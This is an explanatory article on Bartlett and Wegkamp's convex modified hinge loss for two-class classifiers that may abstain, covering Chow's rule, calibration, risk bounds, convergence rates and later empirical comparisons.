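# Bartlett and Wegkamp's hinge loss for classifiers that may abstain

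## When should a classifier decline to answer?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan, or "fraud" or "legitimate" for a payment. Some classifiers can also decline to classify an input, which statisticians call the reject option, or abstention. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, showed how to train a two-category classifier of this kind efficiently when every abstention incurs a fixed penalty, and bounded how far the result falls short of the best possible rule. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Peter Bartlett, a professor at Berkeley, and Marten Wegkamp, now a professor at Cornell, both work in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from data. Researchers still cite the paper for its method. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi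 (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, credit it with introducing a convex loss, which a computer can minimise efficiently, for a problem that was already decades old.

### Chow's rule

In a problem with two labels, +1 and −1, let η(x) be the conditional probability that the label is +1 given the input x. If +1 means that the patient has a tumour, and 70 of every 100 scans that look exactly like x come from patients with a tumour, then η(x) = 0.7. This probability is a property of the population of scans, and no classifier has direct access to it, but suppose for now that one did.

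Now put prices on the outcomes. A correct label costs 0, a wrong label costs 1, and abstaining costs d, the rejection cost. For an input x the expected costs are:

- 1 − η(x) for answering +1, since that answer is wrong whenever the label is −1;
- η(x) for answering −1;
- d for abstaining, whatever the label turns out to be.

The best decision is the cheapest of these. So the best rule answers −1 when η(x) is below d, answers +1 when η(x) is above 1 − d, and abstains in between. (At the two boundary points abstaining and answering cost the same, and Bartlett and Wegkamp settle the tie in favour of abstaining.) This is Chow's rule, after the engineer C. K. Chow. With d = 0.2 it gives:

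| η(x) | Cost of answering +1 | Cost of answering −1 | Cost of abstaining | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | answer +1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | abstain |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 | abstain |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | answer −1 |

In the row for 0.7, the label +1 is more than twice as likely as −1, so an ordinary classifier would answer +1. But that answer is wrong three times in ten, which gives an expected loss of 0.3. Declining is better because its loss is only 0.2.

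Bartlett and Wegkamp consider only values of d, the loss for abstaining, between 0 and 1/2. A coin toss is wrong half the time on any input, so its expected loss is 1/2, and choosing the more likely label never does worse. If d is greater than 1/2, answering always has a lower expected loss than abstaining, so the classifier should never abstain. At d = 1/2, the abstention zone shrinks to the single point η(x) = 1/2, and the problem becomes ordinary classification.

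The penalty d for declining to answer can also be read as a limit on error, which many users will find more natural. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers only where its chance of error is below d, so d is the largest probability of error the user will tolerate on any single answer. Setting d = 0.2, for example, means accepting at most a one-in-five chance of a mistake on each answer.

This limit applies to each input separately, and the average error among the answers is usually much lower. For example, if half of all inputs have η(x) = 0.98, 30% have 0.9 and 20% have 0.7, a classifier that must always answer is wrong on 10% of inputs. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule abstains on the last group and errs on 4% of all inputs, which is 5% of those it answers. Its risk, or expected loss, is 0.04 for the errors plus 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the abstentions, a total of 0.08 compared with 0.10 without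 the reject option. The reduction is modest, and it can come only from inputs that are hard to classify.

Bartlett and Wegkamp stress that the user must know d in advance. In their medical example, it reflects the cost of further tests and perhaps the harm of delayed treatment. If a misdiagnosis costs £50,000 more than a correct diagnosis, and a referral costs £10,000 more, then d = 0.2. The set-up penalises all wrong answers equally, which is often a poor fit in medicine because, as Kalan and colleagues point out, missing a high-risk patient may do severe harm, while a false alarm may lead only to unnecessary tests. In their method, the user sets a separate ceiling on each of the two error rates instead of assigning penalties, and the classifier abstains as rarely as those ceilings allow.

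### Chow's reading machines

The rule began with the problem of reading cheques. Chow developed it in two papers, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The earlier one, from 1957, comes from the Burroughs Corporation, where Chow was working on machines that read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal. Worn print and noisy circuits distorted some signals enough to make them ambiguous, so a machine that always named its best match would sometimes misread a digit.

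Chow treated the machine's choice as a problem in statistical decision theory and assigned a weight to every outcome: the lowest to a correct reading, a higher one to a rejection, the highest to a misreading. Different misreadings could carry different weights, since registering a 4 as a 9 may be a worse mistake than registering it as an asterisk. The optimal machine had one channel for each character and an extra "rejection channel", and it picked whichever had the lowest expected loss. When all misreadings weigh the same, the machine rejects a signal if the probability of the likeliest character is below

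(cost of misreading − cost of rejection) / (cost of misreading − cost of correct reading).

With losses of 1 for an error, d for abstaining and 0 for a correct answer, this threshold becomes 1 − d, as in the two-label case above. Chow also proved that no other rule achieves a lower error rate at the same rejection rate. This helps anyone who cannot assign a loss to abstaining but knows how many cases the staff have time to check by hand.

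By 1970 Chow had moved to IBM and asked how many rejections it takes to prevent an error. The answer depends on d, the chance of error for inputs right at the edge of the abstention zone. If d = 0.2, rejecting a hundred more of these inputs avoids twenty errors and discards eighty correct answers, which is five rejections per error avoided. At d = 0.01 it takes a hundred rejections to avoid one error. The first errors therefore take few rejections to remove and the last ones take many, which Chow remarked was common experience among the people who built such machines. Rejections also create work, because somebody has to rescan the rejected characters or look at them.

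A small change in d can sharply change the rates of rejection and error, as one of Chow's examples shows. Two classes are equally common. The measurements of one are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the other between 0.5 and 2.5. Only measurements between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous, and there the first class is always twice as likely as the second, so the best guess is wrong one time in three. This overlap contains 3/8 of all cases. Chow's rule rejects all of them and makes no errors if d is below 1/3, but it rejects nothing and errs on 1/8 of all cases if d is above 1/3.

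The 1970 paper also shows that the error rate of the optimal rule follows from its rejection rates alone. An operator who records how the share of rejects changes as the threshold moves can calculate the error rate without checking any answers. Like everything else in this part of the theory, this works only if the probabilities the classifier uses are the true ones, and Chow had conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise are usually hard to obtain.

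### Learning the rule from examples

In practice, the designer doesn't know η(x) and must approximate Chow's rule from a sample of n inputs with their correct labels. The excess risk is the learned rule's expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss. Herbei and Wegkamp analysed two ways of approximating Chow's rule in a 2006 paper that directly preceded Wegkamp's paper with Bartlett.

One approach is to estimate η(x) from the data and plug the estimate into Chow's rule. Bartlett and Wegkamp summarise the earlier result that the speed at which the excess risk shrinks depends on how accurate the estimate is and how η(x) behaves near d and 1 − d. Suppose again that d = 0.2. If the estimate is 0.95 and the true value is 0.88, the decision is still correct because both numbers are above 0.8. If the estimate is 0.82 and the true value is 0.78, the error is smaller, but the classifier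 answers when it should abstain, and its expected loss is 0.22 instead of 0.20. Estimation errors increase the risk only when they put the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold, and the increase is small when the true value is close to that threshold. The plug-in method therefore learns quickly if few inputs have η(x) near 0.2 or 0.8.

Chow's rule is optimal for the true probabilities, but the plug-in approach loses that guarantee when its estimates are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study in pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors. The study proposes a separate threshold for each class, and results on remote-sensing images favoured this method. A designer who takes the plug-in approach therefore relies heavily on the estimates being good where accuracy matters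 most.

The other way does not estimate probabilities. The classifier computes a single number, the score f(x), and compares it with a threshold δ. It answers +1 if the score is above δ, answers −1 if the score is below −δ, and otherwise abstains. Training selects, from some family of scoring functions, the one with the lowest average cost on the sample. This is called empirical risk minimisation. It is attractive in theory because it directly minimises the cost that the user cares about, and Herbei and Wegkamp proved good bounds on its excess risk.

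Minimizing the average loss on a sample directly is often very hard, because the loss changes only in jumps. Suppose an example has label +1 and the classifier abstains when the score is between −0.5 and +0.5 (δ = 0.5). At a score of −0.60, the classifier wrongly answers −1 and the loss is 1. Raising the score to −0.55 leaves the loss at 1. The loss drops to d, the loss for abstaining, when the score reaches −0.5, and to 0 when the score passes +0.5. Standard training methods make small adjustments and keep those that help, but between jumps no small adjustment changes the loss. Trying every possibility is also impractical, because the number of ways that even a linear score can divide the sample grows exponentially with the number of features.

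### Replacing the staircase with a slope

Ordinary classification, where every input gets an answer, has the same difficulty, and researchers had long handled it by replacing the true loss with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise. They usually require the surrogate to be convex, which means roughly that its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips, so steps that keep leading downhill end at the lowest point. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the average surrogate loss over the whole sample is convex too.

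The best-known surrogate of this kind is the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − z}. Here z = y·f(x) is the margin, the true label times the score, which is positive when the score has the right sign. The loss is 0 for a margin of 1 or more, 0.6 for a margin of 0.4, and 2 for a margin of −1. Whenever the margin is below 1, increasing it reduces the loss. The support vector machine, one of the standard classifiers of the time, minimises the average hinge loss while keeping the scoring function from becoming too complicated.

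A surrogate is only useful if minimising it also solves the original problem. A surrogate is calibrated if the function that minimises its expected value, among all possible functions, yields the optimal rule. (This differs from calibrated probabilities, which are predictions that match observed frequencies.) Designers of classification systems still work to this standard. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) build hinge losses for systems that send each input to one of several models, and prove that driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also minimises the true cost.

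For ordinary classification the hinge loss passes this test. For classification with a reject option it fails, and a short calculation shows how. Fix an input and write η for η(x). If the classifier gives it a score z between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

η(1 − z) + (1 − η)(1 + z) = 1 + z(1 − 2η).

This is a straight line in z. It slopes downwards when η is above 1/2, so the best score is +1, and upwards when η is below 1/2, so the best score is −1. Scores beyond these two values only add to the loss. The best score therefore depends only on which side of 1/2 η falls. Inputs with η = 0.7 and η = 0.9 both get a score of +1. With d = 0.2, Chow's rule abstains at η = 0.7 and answers at η = 0.9, but no threshold δ can separate the two inputs because their scores are identical.

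Engineers had been adding reject options to support vector machines for some years, and Bartlett and Wegkamp call the empirical results encouraging. With a limited sample and a restricted family of functions, the scores vary, and a low score may well be a sign of a hard case. But nothing in the hinge loss implies that a threshold on those scores should approach Chow's rule as the data grow. These methods lacked a convex loss that was as computationally convenient as the hinge loss but whose ideal score takes three values instead of two, changing from one to the next exactly at η = d and η = 1 − d.

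## How does the 2008 hinge loss work, and what does it guarantee?

Bartlett and Wegkamp get the third ideal score by adding a bend to the hinge loss. With z = y·f(x) again standing for the margin, the modified hinge loss is

- φ(z) = 1 − az when z is negative;
- φ(z) = 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1;
- φ(z) = 0 when z is 1 or more,

where a = (1 − d)/d. To the right of zero this is the ordinary hinge loss. To the left it is steeper, and the steepness depends on the rejection cost. With d = 0.2 the slope a is 4, so a margin of −1 costs 5 instead of the ordinary hinge's 2. With d = 0.01 the slope is 99. At d = 1/2 it is 1, the extra bend disappears and the ordinary hinge loss comes back. The graph only ever gets flatter from left to right, so the loss is convex.

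### Why zero can be the best score

Take an input with conditional probability η and give it a score z between 0 and 1. If the label is +1, the loss is 1 − z. If the label is −1, the margin is −z and the loss is 1 + az. The expected loss is therefore

η(1 − z) + (1 − η)(1 + az) = 1 + z(1 − d − η)/d.

Raising the score above zero lowers the expected loss only if η is greater than 1 − d. By symmetry, lowering the score below zero reduces the loss only if η is less than d. Between those two values, any move away from zero increases the expected loss, so zero is the best score.

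It may help to think of the score as a stake in a bet. Each unit of score in favour of +1 wins 1 if the label is +1 and loses a if it is −1. With a = 4 the bet is worth taking only when the chance of winning exceeds four in five. The ordinary hinge loss offers even odds, so any probability above one half justifies a bet. For d = 0.2 the expected losses are:

| Score | Modified hinge, η = 0.7 | Ordinary hinge, η = 0.7 | Modified hinge, η = 0.9 | Ordinary hinge, η = 0.9 |
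|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At η = 0.7 the modified loss is lowest at a score of 0, so the classifier abstains, while the ordinary loss is lowest at +1. At η = 0.9 both losses are lowest at +1. Scores beyond +1 or −1 never help, because the loss stops falling for a correct answer but keeps rising for a wrong one.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that, among all functions, the one with the lowest expected modified hinge loss takes the values −1, 0 and +1 exactly where Chow's rule answers −1, abstains and answers +1. The loss is therefore calibrated. Any threshold δ strictly between 0 and 1 then turns these ideal scores into Chow's rule. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, point out that this range of thresholds is unusual, since the other losses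 they examined need one specific threshold.

The second part of Proposition 1 is that the lowest surrogate risk, multiplied by d, equals the lowest true risk. The table shows this for individual inputs, with d = 0.2. At η = 0.9 the lowest expected hinge loss is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 is the chance that the answer +1 is wrong. At η = 0.7 the lowest expected hinge loss is 1, and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 is the loss for abstaining.

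### From a small surrogate risk to a small true risk

No training method finds the ideal function exactly, so one also needs to know what a near miss costs. For ordinary classification, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, had worked out how to convert excess surrogate risk into excess true risk for a very wide range of losses. Theorem 2 of the 2008 paper does this for the modified hinge loss with a reject option. For any scoring function and any threshold δ up to 1/2,

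excess risk ≤ (d/δ) × excess surrogate risk.

The factor is 1 for thresholds δ above 1/2 and up to 1 − d. At δ = 1/2 it is 2d, its smallest value. For example, with d = 0.2 and δ = 1/2, a scoring function whose surrogate risk is within 0.05 of the minimum gives a classifier whose expected cost is within 0.02 of that of Chow's rule.

The proof treats one input at a time and goes through the three possible outputs: −1, abstain and +1. For each output it compares two quantities. One is the amount by which that output raises the true expected cost above the minimum. The other is the smallest amount by which any score producing that output raises the expected surrogate loss. Here are three mistakes with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.5:

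| η | Best decision | Decision made | Extra true cost | Smallest extra surrogate loss | 2d × extra surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | answer +1 | abstain | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | abstain | answer +1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | answer −1 | answer +1 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.9 |

In every row, the last column is at least as large as the extra true cost. The same holds for all other values of η, and averaging over inputs gives the theorem.

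The first two rows also show why the middle threshold, δ = 1/2, is best. When the classifier wrongly abstains, its score can be as high as δ, which is 1 − δ below the ideal score of 1. The extra surrogate loss is then (1 − δ)/d times the extra true cost. When it wrongly answers, its score can be barely above δ, where the ideal score is 0, and the ratio is δ/d. The classifier can therefore wrongly answer with little extra surrogate loss if the threshold is low, and wrongly abstain with little if it is high. The bound must hold in both cases, so it depends on the smaller ratio. Yuan and Wegkamp write the factor as d/min{δ, 1 − δ}, which is smallest at δ = 1/2. For δ above 1/2, it is also tighter than the original result. At d = 0.2 and δ = 0.6, for example, it is 0.5 instead of 1.

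(Readers who check the proof should know that Proposition 4, its intermediate step, appears to have the ratio upside down in print. It has δ/d where the appendix derives d/δ, and Theorem 2 needs the appendix's version.)

A threshold that minimises a bound need not minimise the cost itself. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, reached essentially the same loss by a different route. They wanted accurate estimates of η only near d and 1 − d, where the decision changes, so they built a "double hinge" that touches the logistic loss, a standard loss for estimating probabilities, at the two corresponding scores. When both kinds of error cost the same, their loss is a rescaled version of Bartlett and Wegkamp's, and training with either gives equivalent scores. But they derive their threshold from the probability estimate. On Bartlett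 and Wegkamp's scale, it is about 0.55 when d = 0.2, 1/2 near d = 0.24, and about 0.13 when d = 0.45. All these thresholds give the same decisions with ideal scores, but not with scores learned from limited data. In that case, when the cost d of abstaining is high, δ = 1/2 leads to more abstentions than the probabilistic threshold.

### The training problem

The modified loss would be of little use if it were harder to minimise than the hinge loss. Theorem 5 shows that it is only slightly more work. The scoring functions are those of a support vector machine, built from a kernel K(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Training looks for the function f with the lowest total modified hinge loss on the n examples, subject to a limit r on its norm, which measures how complicated f is. The space of candidates may have infinitely many dimensions, but the solution always has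 the form

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x),

so the computer needs to find only one weight αᵢ for each training example. (These weights have nothing to do with the margin exponent α below.)

The next step splits the loss in two:

φ(z) = max{0, 1 − z} + ((1 − 2d)/d) × max{0, −z}.

The first part is the ordinary hinge loss, and the second is an extra penalty on scores with the wrong sign. With d = 0.2 the penalty has weight 3, which adds to the hinge's slope of 1 to give the slope of 4. Solvers replace each maximum with an extra unknown called a slack variable. For the i-th example, with margin zᵢ, the variable ξᵢ must be at least 0 and at least 1 − zᵢ, and a second variable γᵢ must be at least 0 and at least −zᵢ. The solver minimises the average of ξᵢ + ((1 − 2d)/d)γᵢ, which pushes each variable down to the larger of its two limits. At a margin of −0.5 that gives ξ = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, for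 a loss of 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3, the same as 1 + 4 × 0.5.

The objective and these constraints are linear in the unknowns, and the limit on the norm is a convex quadratic constraint. General-purpose software solves such problems efficiently and reaches the global minimum, without the combinatorial search that makes direct minimisation of the true cost so hard. An ordinary support vector machine needs one slack variable per example and this one needs two, so the reject option adds n unknowns.

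### Why inputs near the thresholds slow learning down

Theorem 2 converts surrogate risk into true risk, but it doesn't establish how many examples are needed to make the surrogate risk small. Training here means picking, from some family of functions, the one with the lowest average surrogate loss on n examples. The excess loss of a candidate f on an example is its surrogate loss minus that of the ideal function. The mean of the excess loss is the excess surrogate risk of f, but training can use only the average over the n examples, which typically differs from the mean by about √(variance/n). If the variance stays fixed, training can't reliably distinguish f from the ideal function once the excess surrogate risk falls below roughly 1/√n.

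The difference between two scores' losses can have a large variance even when its mean is zero. With d = 0.2, take an input with η = 0.8, exactly on the upper threshold. A score of 0 always gives a loss of 1. A score of +1 gives a loss of 0 four times in five and a loss of 5 otherwise, so its mean loss is also 1. The difference between the two losses is −1 or +4, with a variance of 4. Inputs like this add noise to the comparison and give the training method no useful information. Away from the thresholds, the expected loss rises steadily as the score moves away from its ideal value, so if the excess risk is small, the score must be close to ideal and the losses can't differ much on any example.

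Bartlett and Wegkamp therefore assume that few inputs lie near the thresholds. Their margin condition with exponent α requires, for some constant c and every t > 0, that

P(|η(X) − d| ≤ t) ≤ c·t^α and P(|η(X) − (1 − d)| ≤ t) ≤ c·t^α.

When d = 1/2, this is the condition that Alexandre Tsybakov had introduced for ordinary classification. Herbei and Wegkamp had already used the two-threshold version for plug-in rules. Wegkamp and Yuan (2011), in *Support vector machines with a reject option*, explain what different values of the exponent α mean. When α = 0, the condition always holds. If η(X) has a density around d and 1 − d, then α = 1. If α is infinite, η(X) is always at least some fixed positive distance from both thresholds.

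Inputs with η near 1/2 do not make learning harder here unless d is also close to 1/2, because the decision to abstain on them is easy even though no classifier can label them reliably. A problem with many such inputs can therefore be easier to learn with a reject option than without one.

Lemma 8 makes the link to variance precise. If the margin condition holds and the scoring functions are bounded, then the mean square of the excess loss, which is at least its variance, is at most a constant times

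(excess surrogate risk)^(α/(1+α)).

The comparison becomes less noisy as a candidate gets closer to the ideal function. Statisticians call this a Bernstein condition. In *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (2015), van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues showed that it is one of many conditions for fast learning, nearly all of which are special cases of a single condition. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe had earlier obtained fast rates for strictly convex losses, but the modified hinge loss is made of straight pieces, so it needed a separate argument. For the ordinary support vector machine, the case d = 1/2, the lemma also removes a technical restriction that some earlier analyses had placed on how often η(X) may be near 0 or 1.

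A rough calculation shows how the lemma affects the convergence rate. If a candidate has excess surrogate risk ε, training can rule it out once ε exceeds the noise, which is now about √(ε^β/n) with β = α/(1 + α). Solving for ε gives n^(−1/(2−β)), or n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). This is n^(−1/2) when α = 0 and approaches 1/n as α grows.

### The rate, and how much it depends on the family of functions

The calculation considers one candidate at a time, but a rich family gives training more chances to find a function that looks good by luck. Theorem 12 accounts for this with a number p between 0 and 2. To describe every function in the family to within an accuracy ε, one needs a finite list of representatives, and the logarithm of the length of that list may grow no faster than ε^(−p). The theorem then bounds the expected excess surrogate risk of the learned function by

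2 × (lowest excess surrogate risk in the family) + C′ × n^(−(1+α)/(2+p+α+pα)),

where C′ does not depend on n. The exponents work out as follows:

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| p = 1 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| p = 2 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1/3 |

For p = 0, cutting the second term to a tenth takes 100 times as much data when α = 0, about 32 times as much when α = 1, and 10 times as much when α is infinite. For p = 1, it takes 100 times as much even in the most favourable case. The margin condition helps in every row, but a rich family can cancel the whole gain. The training method does not require α, which nobody can read directly from the data because η is unknown.

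A finite family has p = 0. For smooth functions, p is the number of input features divided by the order of smoothness, so with ten features the theorem applies only if the functions have smoothness of order five or more. The support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a common choice, has a much better rate in theory. If the norm limit and the kernel width are fixed and there are k features, the rate lies between √(logᵏ⁺¹(n)/n) and logᵏ⁺¹(n)/n, which is p = 0 apart from the logarithms. But with ten features and a million examples, log¹¹(n) is more than three trillion, so the bound is uninformative at that sample size unless its unspecified constant is extremely small. The result is best taken as a description of how the error eventually shrinks, and it gives no practical guide to how many scans or cheques a designer should collect.

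The first term of the bound, the approximation error, can matter more than the second. It measures how close the best function in the family comes to the ideal one, and more data does not reduce it. Suppose d = 0.2 and the best available function has an excess surrogate risk of 0.05. Even with unlimited data, Theorems 2 and 12 together guarantee only that the excess risk is at most 0.4 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.04. In the example of the previous section, where Chow's rule had a risk of 0.08, that would allow a risk of 0.12, which is worse than the 0.10 of the best classifier that always answers. (Bartlett and Wegkamp note that the factor 2 can be brought closer to 1 if C′ is made larger.) To make the approximation error vanish, a designer has to enlarge the family as the sample grows, which makes the second term shrink more slowly. Calibration doesn't remove this difficulty, because no real training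 method searches all possible functions.

### Assumptions about the task and the data

The guarantees cover problems with two classes where both kinds of error carry the same loss. They also assume that the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and they measure risk on that distribution, so neither theorem bounds the classifier's risk on later cases from a different one.

Because d sets the slope of the loss, a designer who changes d has to train the classifier again. Lowering d from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, raises a from 4 to 9. Adjusting the threshold δ instead would not work, because the ideal scores for η = 0.85 and η = 0.99 are both +1 when d = 0.2. No threshold on those scores can make the classifier abstain on the first input and answer the second, as it should when d = 0.1. Grandvalet and colleagues observe that a loss of this kind can't give consistent estimates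 of η except at the two thresholds. They count this as an advantage because it allows sparse solutions, in which many training examples get a weight of zero, but it is a drawback for a user whose rejection cost may change.

The rate in Theorem 12 also holds only for functions from a bounded family fixed in advance. Users of support vector machines more often penalise the function's norm in the training objective than set a hard limit on it. Varying the penalty produces the same set of solutions as varying the limit, but the limit that corresponds to a given penalty depends on the data, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Bartlett and Wegkamp say only that the penalised version "requires more work". Wegkamp had already proved a bound for training with a different penalty, on the absolute sizes of the coefficients, in *Lasso type classifiers with a reject option* (2007).

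## What did later research confirm, correct and extend?

Bartlett and Wegkamp gave one convex loss that suits the reject option. Yuan and Wegkamp asked which other convex losses do, and found a test that needs only two derivatives. For a convex loss φ and a threshold δ > 0, the scores that minimise the expected loss yield Chow's rule exactly when φ has a derivative at both δ and −δ, φ′(δ) is negative, and

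φ′(δ) / (φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = d.

The equation comes from the inputs where abstaining and answering are equally good. When η = 1 − d, the ideal score should equal the threshold δ. The expected loss of a score z is ηφ(z) + (1 − η)φ(−z), and its derivative is zero at the minimum, so (1 − d)φ′(δ) = dφ′(−δ). Rearranging gives the condition. Without a reject option, only the derivative at 0 matters.

The ordinary hinge loss has slope −1 everywhere below 1, so the ratio is 1/2 for every threshold below 1. The ratio is 0 for thresholds above 1 and undefined at 1, where the loss has no derivative. Since d lies between 0 and 1/2, no threshold gives a ratio equal to d. The modified hinge has slope −a below zero and −1 between 0 and 1, so its ratio is 1/(1 + a), which equals d, for every threshold between 0 and 1.

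Several standard losses pass the test without any modification, provided the designer picks the right threshold:

| Loss | φ(z) | Threshold δ | At d = 0.2 | At d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 1 − 2d | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(1/d − 1) | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ log(1/d − 1) | 0.69 | 1.10 |

The ideal score is 2η − 1 for the squared loss and log(η/(1 − η)) for the logistic loss. Because η can be computed from either score, a user who changes d only has to move the threshold, whereas with the modified hinge they have to retrain the classifier.

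In exchange, the modified hinge gives a tighter bound on excess risk in terms of excess surrogate risk. When δ = 1/2, the excess risk is at most 2d times the excess surrogate risk. For the squared loss, the bound is the square root of the excess surrogate risk, and for the logistic loss it is √2 times that square root. At d = 0.2, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.004 with the modified hinge, 0.1 with the squared loss and 0.14 with the logistic loss.

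These numbers overstate the modified hinge's advantage. The margin condition improves the exponent for the smooth losses from 1/2 to (1 + α)/(2 + α), but it doesn't improve the modified hinge's bound, which is already linear. Training also reduces the excess surrogate risk faster for the smooth losses, at a rate of about 1/n for a small family of functions that contains the ideal one. Together, these improvements give n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), apart from logarithms, the same rate that Bartlett and Wegkamp obtained for the modified hinge when p = 0. The linear bound keeps its advantage for approximation error, which the other bounds magnify by taking a square root. Even there, the comparison depends on the task, because the ideal function for the modified hinge jumps between three values, while the one for the squared loss is as smooth as η.

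Yuan and Wegkamp also let the two kinds of error have different losses. If the loss is 1 for a missed tumour, 0.5 for a false alarm and 0.2 for abstaining, the best rule is to predict +1 when η is above 0.6 and −1 when it is below 0.2. The classifier then needs a separate score threshold for each label.

### Does the modified loss help in practice?

Wegkamp and Yuan tested the modified hinge in a simulation with d = 0.25. Each training set had 50 examples of each class and 200 features, only two of which were informative. They compared the method with a support vector machine that could not abstain, and penalised the absolute sizes of the coefficients in both. Over 200 runs, the method that could abstain had the lower excess risk.

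That result is weak evidence about the loss itself, because the competitor could not have matched it. The distributions in the simulation are simple enough to calculate the lowest possible risk, which is about 0.159 for a classifier that always answers and 0.127 for Chow's rule, so the ordinary machine would have an excess risk of at least 0.032 even with unlimited data. A comparison with an ordinary support vector machine that abstains when its score is close to zero would be more informative.

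Grandvalet and colleagues ran that comparison on four medical datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test cases ten times. They set d = 0.45 and chose the width of the ordinary machine's abstention band by cross-validation, trying several widths on held-out parts of the training data. They also trained with the modified loss and applied two thresholds to the resulting scores: Bartlett and Wegkamp's δ = 1/2 and one of their own, derived from estimated probabilities.

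| Dataset | Cost, ordinary hinge | Cost, modified, δ = 1/2 | Cost, modified, own threshold | Rejected, ordinary hinge | Rejected, modified, δ = 1/2 | Rejected, modified, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Liver | 0.289 | 0.309 | 0.288 | 3.3% | 34.5% | 7.9% |
| Thyroid | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.231 | 7.5% | 24.3% | 6.9% |

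The differences in average loss are not significant, but the methods behave very differently, especially on the liver data, where the 2008 rule declined to classify a third of the patients. It misclassified 15.4% of all test patients, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary machine. Among the patients each method classified, the error rates were 23.5% and 28.3%. With each abstention counted as 0.45 of an error, the reduction in errors roughly offset the extra abstentions.

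A rejection cost of 0.45 is also a weak test of the modified loss, because the slope to the left of zero is then only 1.22 and the loss barely differs from the ordinary hinge. Grandvalet and colleagues chose this value to separate the two thresholds. They report that lower rejection costs greatly reduced the error rate on answered cases in the liver and Pima data, but still brought no significant gain over the ordinary machine. They add that equal error costs favour the ordinary machine, which then needs only one threshold.

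So calibration produced no measurable improvement on these small datasets. In 2016, however, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri reported in *Learning with Rejection* that the modified hinge outperformed several other losses, including the ordinary hinge, for classifiers that abstain on low scores. They used the modified hinge as the baseline for a more radical proposal.

### Learning when to reject as a separate function

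Every method described so far abstains when the score is close to zero. Cortes and colleagues argue that this can force a classifier to abstain on the wrong inputs. In a numerical version of their example, which has a single feature x, the label is always +1 above x = 0, always −1 between −1 and 0, and equally likely to be either below −1. The best linear score is x, which labels everything above −1 correctly. The classifier should abstain below −1, but the scores closest to zero belong to inputs around x = 0, where the labels are certain. A threshold wide enough to reject x = −3 also rejects every input between −3 and 3.

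Their remedy is to learn two functions together: h(x), whose sign gives the label, and r(x), which decides whether to answer. The classifier abstains when r(x) is zero or negative. For training they use the convex loss

max{1 + (r − y·h)/2, d(1 − r/(1 − 2d)), 0}.

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises abstaining. With d = 0.2, the ideal values are r = 0.6 and h = ±2.6 where Chow's rule answers, and r = −0.96 and h = 0 where it abstains. The signs of r and h reproduce Chow's rule, so this loss is calibrated too. It also has a linear bound on the excess risk, though the factor 1/((1 − d)(1 − 2d)) grows without limit as d approaches 1/2.

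Cortes and colleagues themselves give a good reply to the objection to score thresholds. If the classifier may use any function, it can take h(x) = η(x) − 1/2 and abstain when the size of h(x) is at most 1/2 − d, which is Chow's rule. In the example above, a flexible score would be zero everywhere below −1. The problem arises because a linear score cannot do this, so the argument for a separate rejection function is strongest when the family of scores is small.

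Their experiments used flexible kernels as well as linear ones, and tuned both methods, including the threshold for the modified hinge, on validation data. At d = 0.25 they found:

| Dataset | Cost, modified hinge | Cost, separate rejection function | Rejected, modified hinge | Rejected, separate function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9.3% | 5.2% |
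| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 87.5% | 43.9% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 39.7% | 98.0% |

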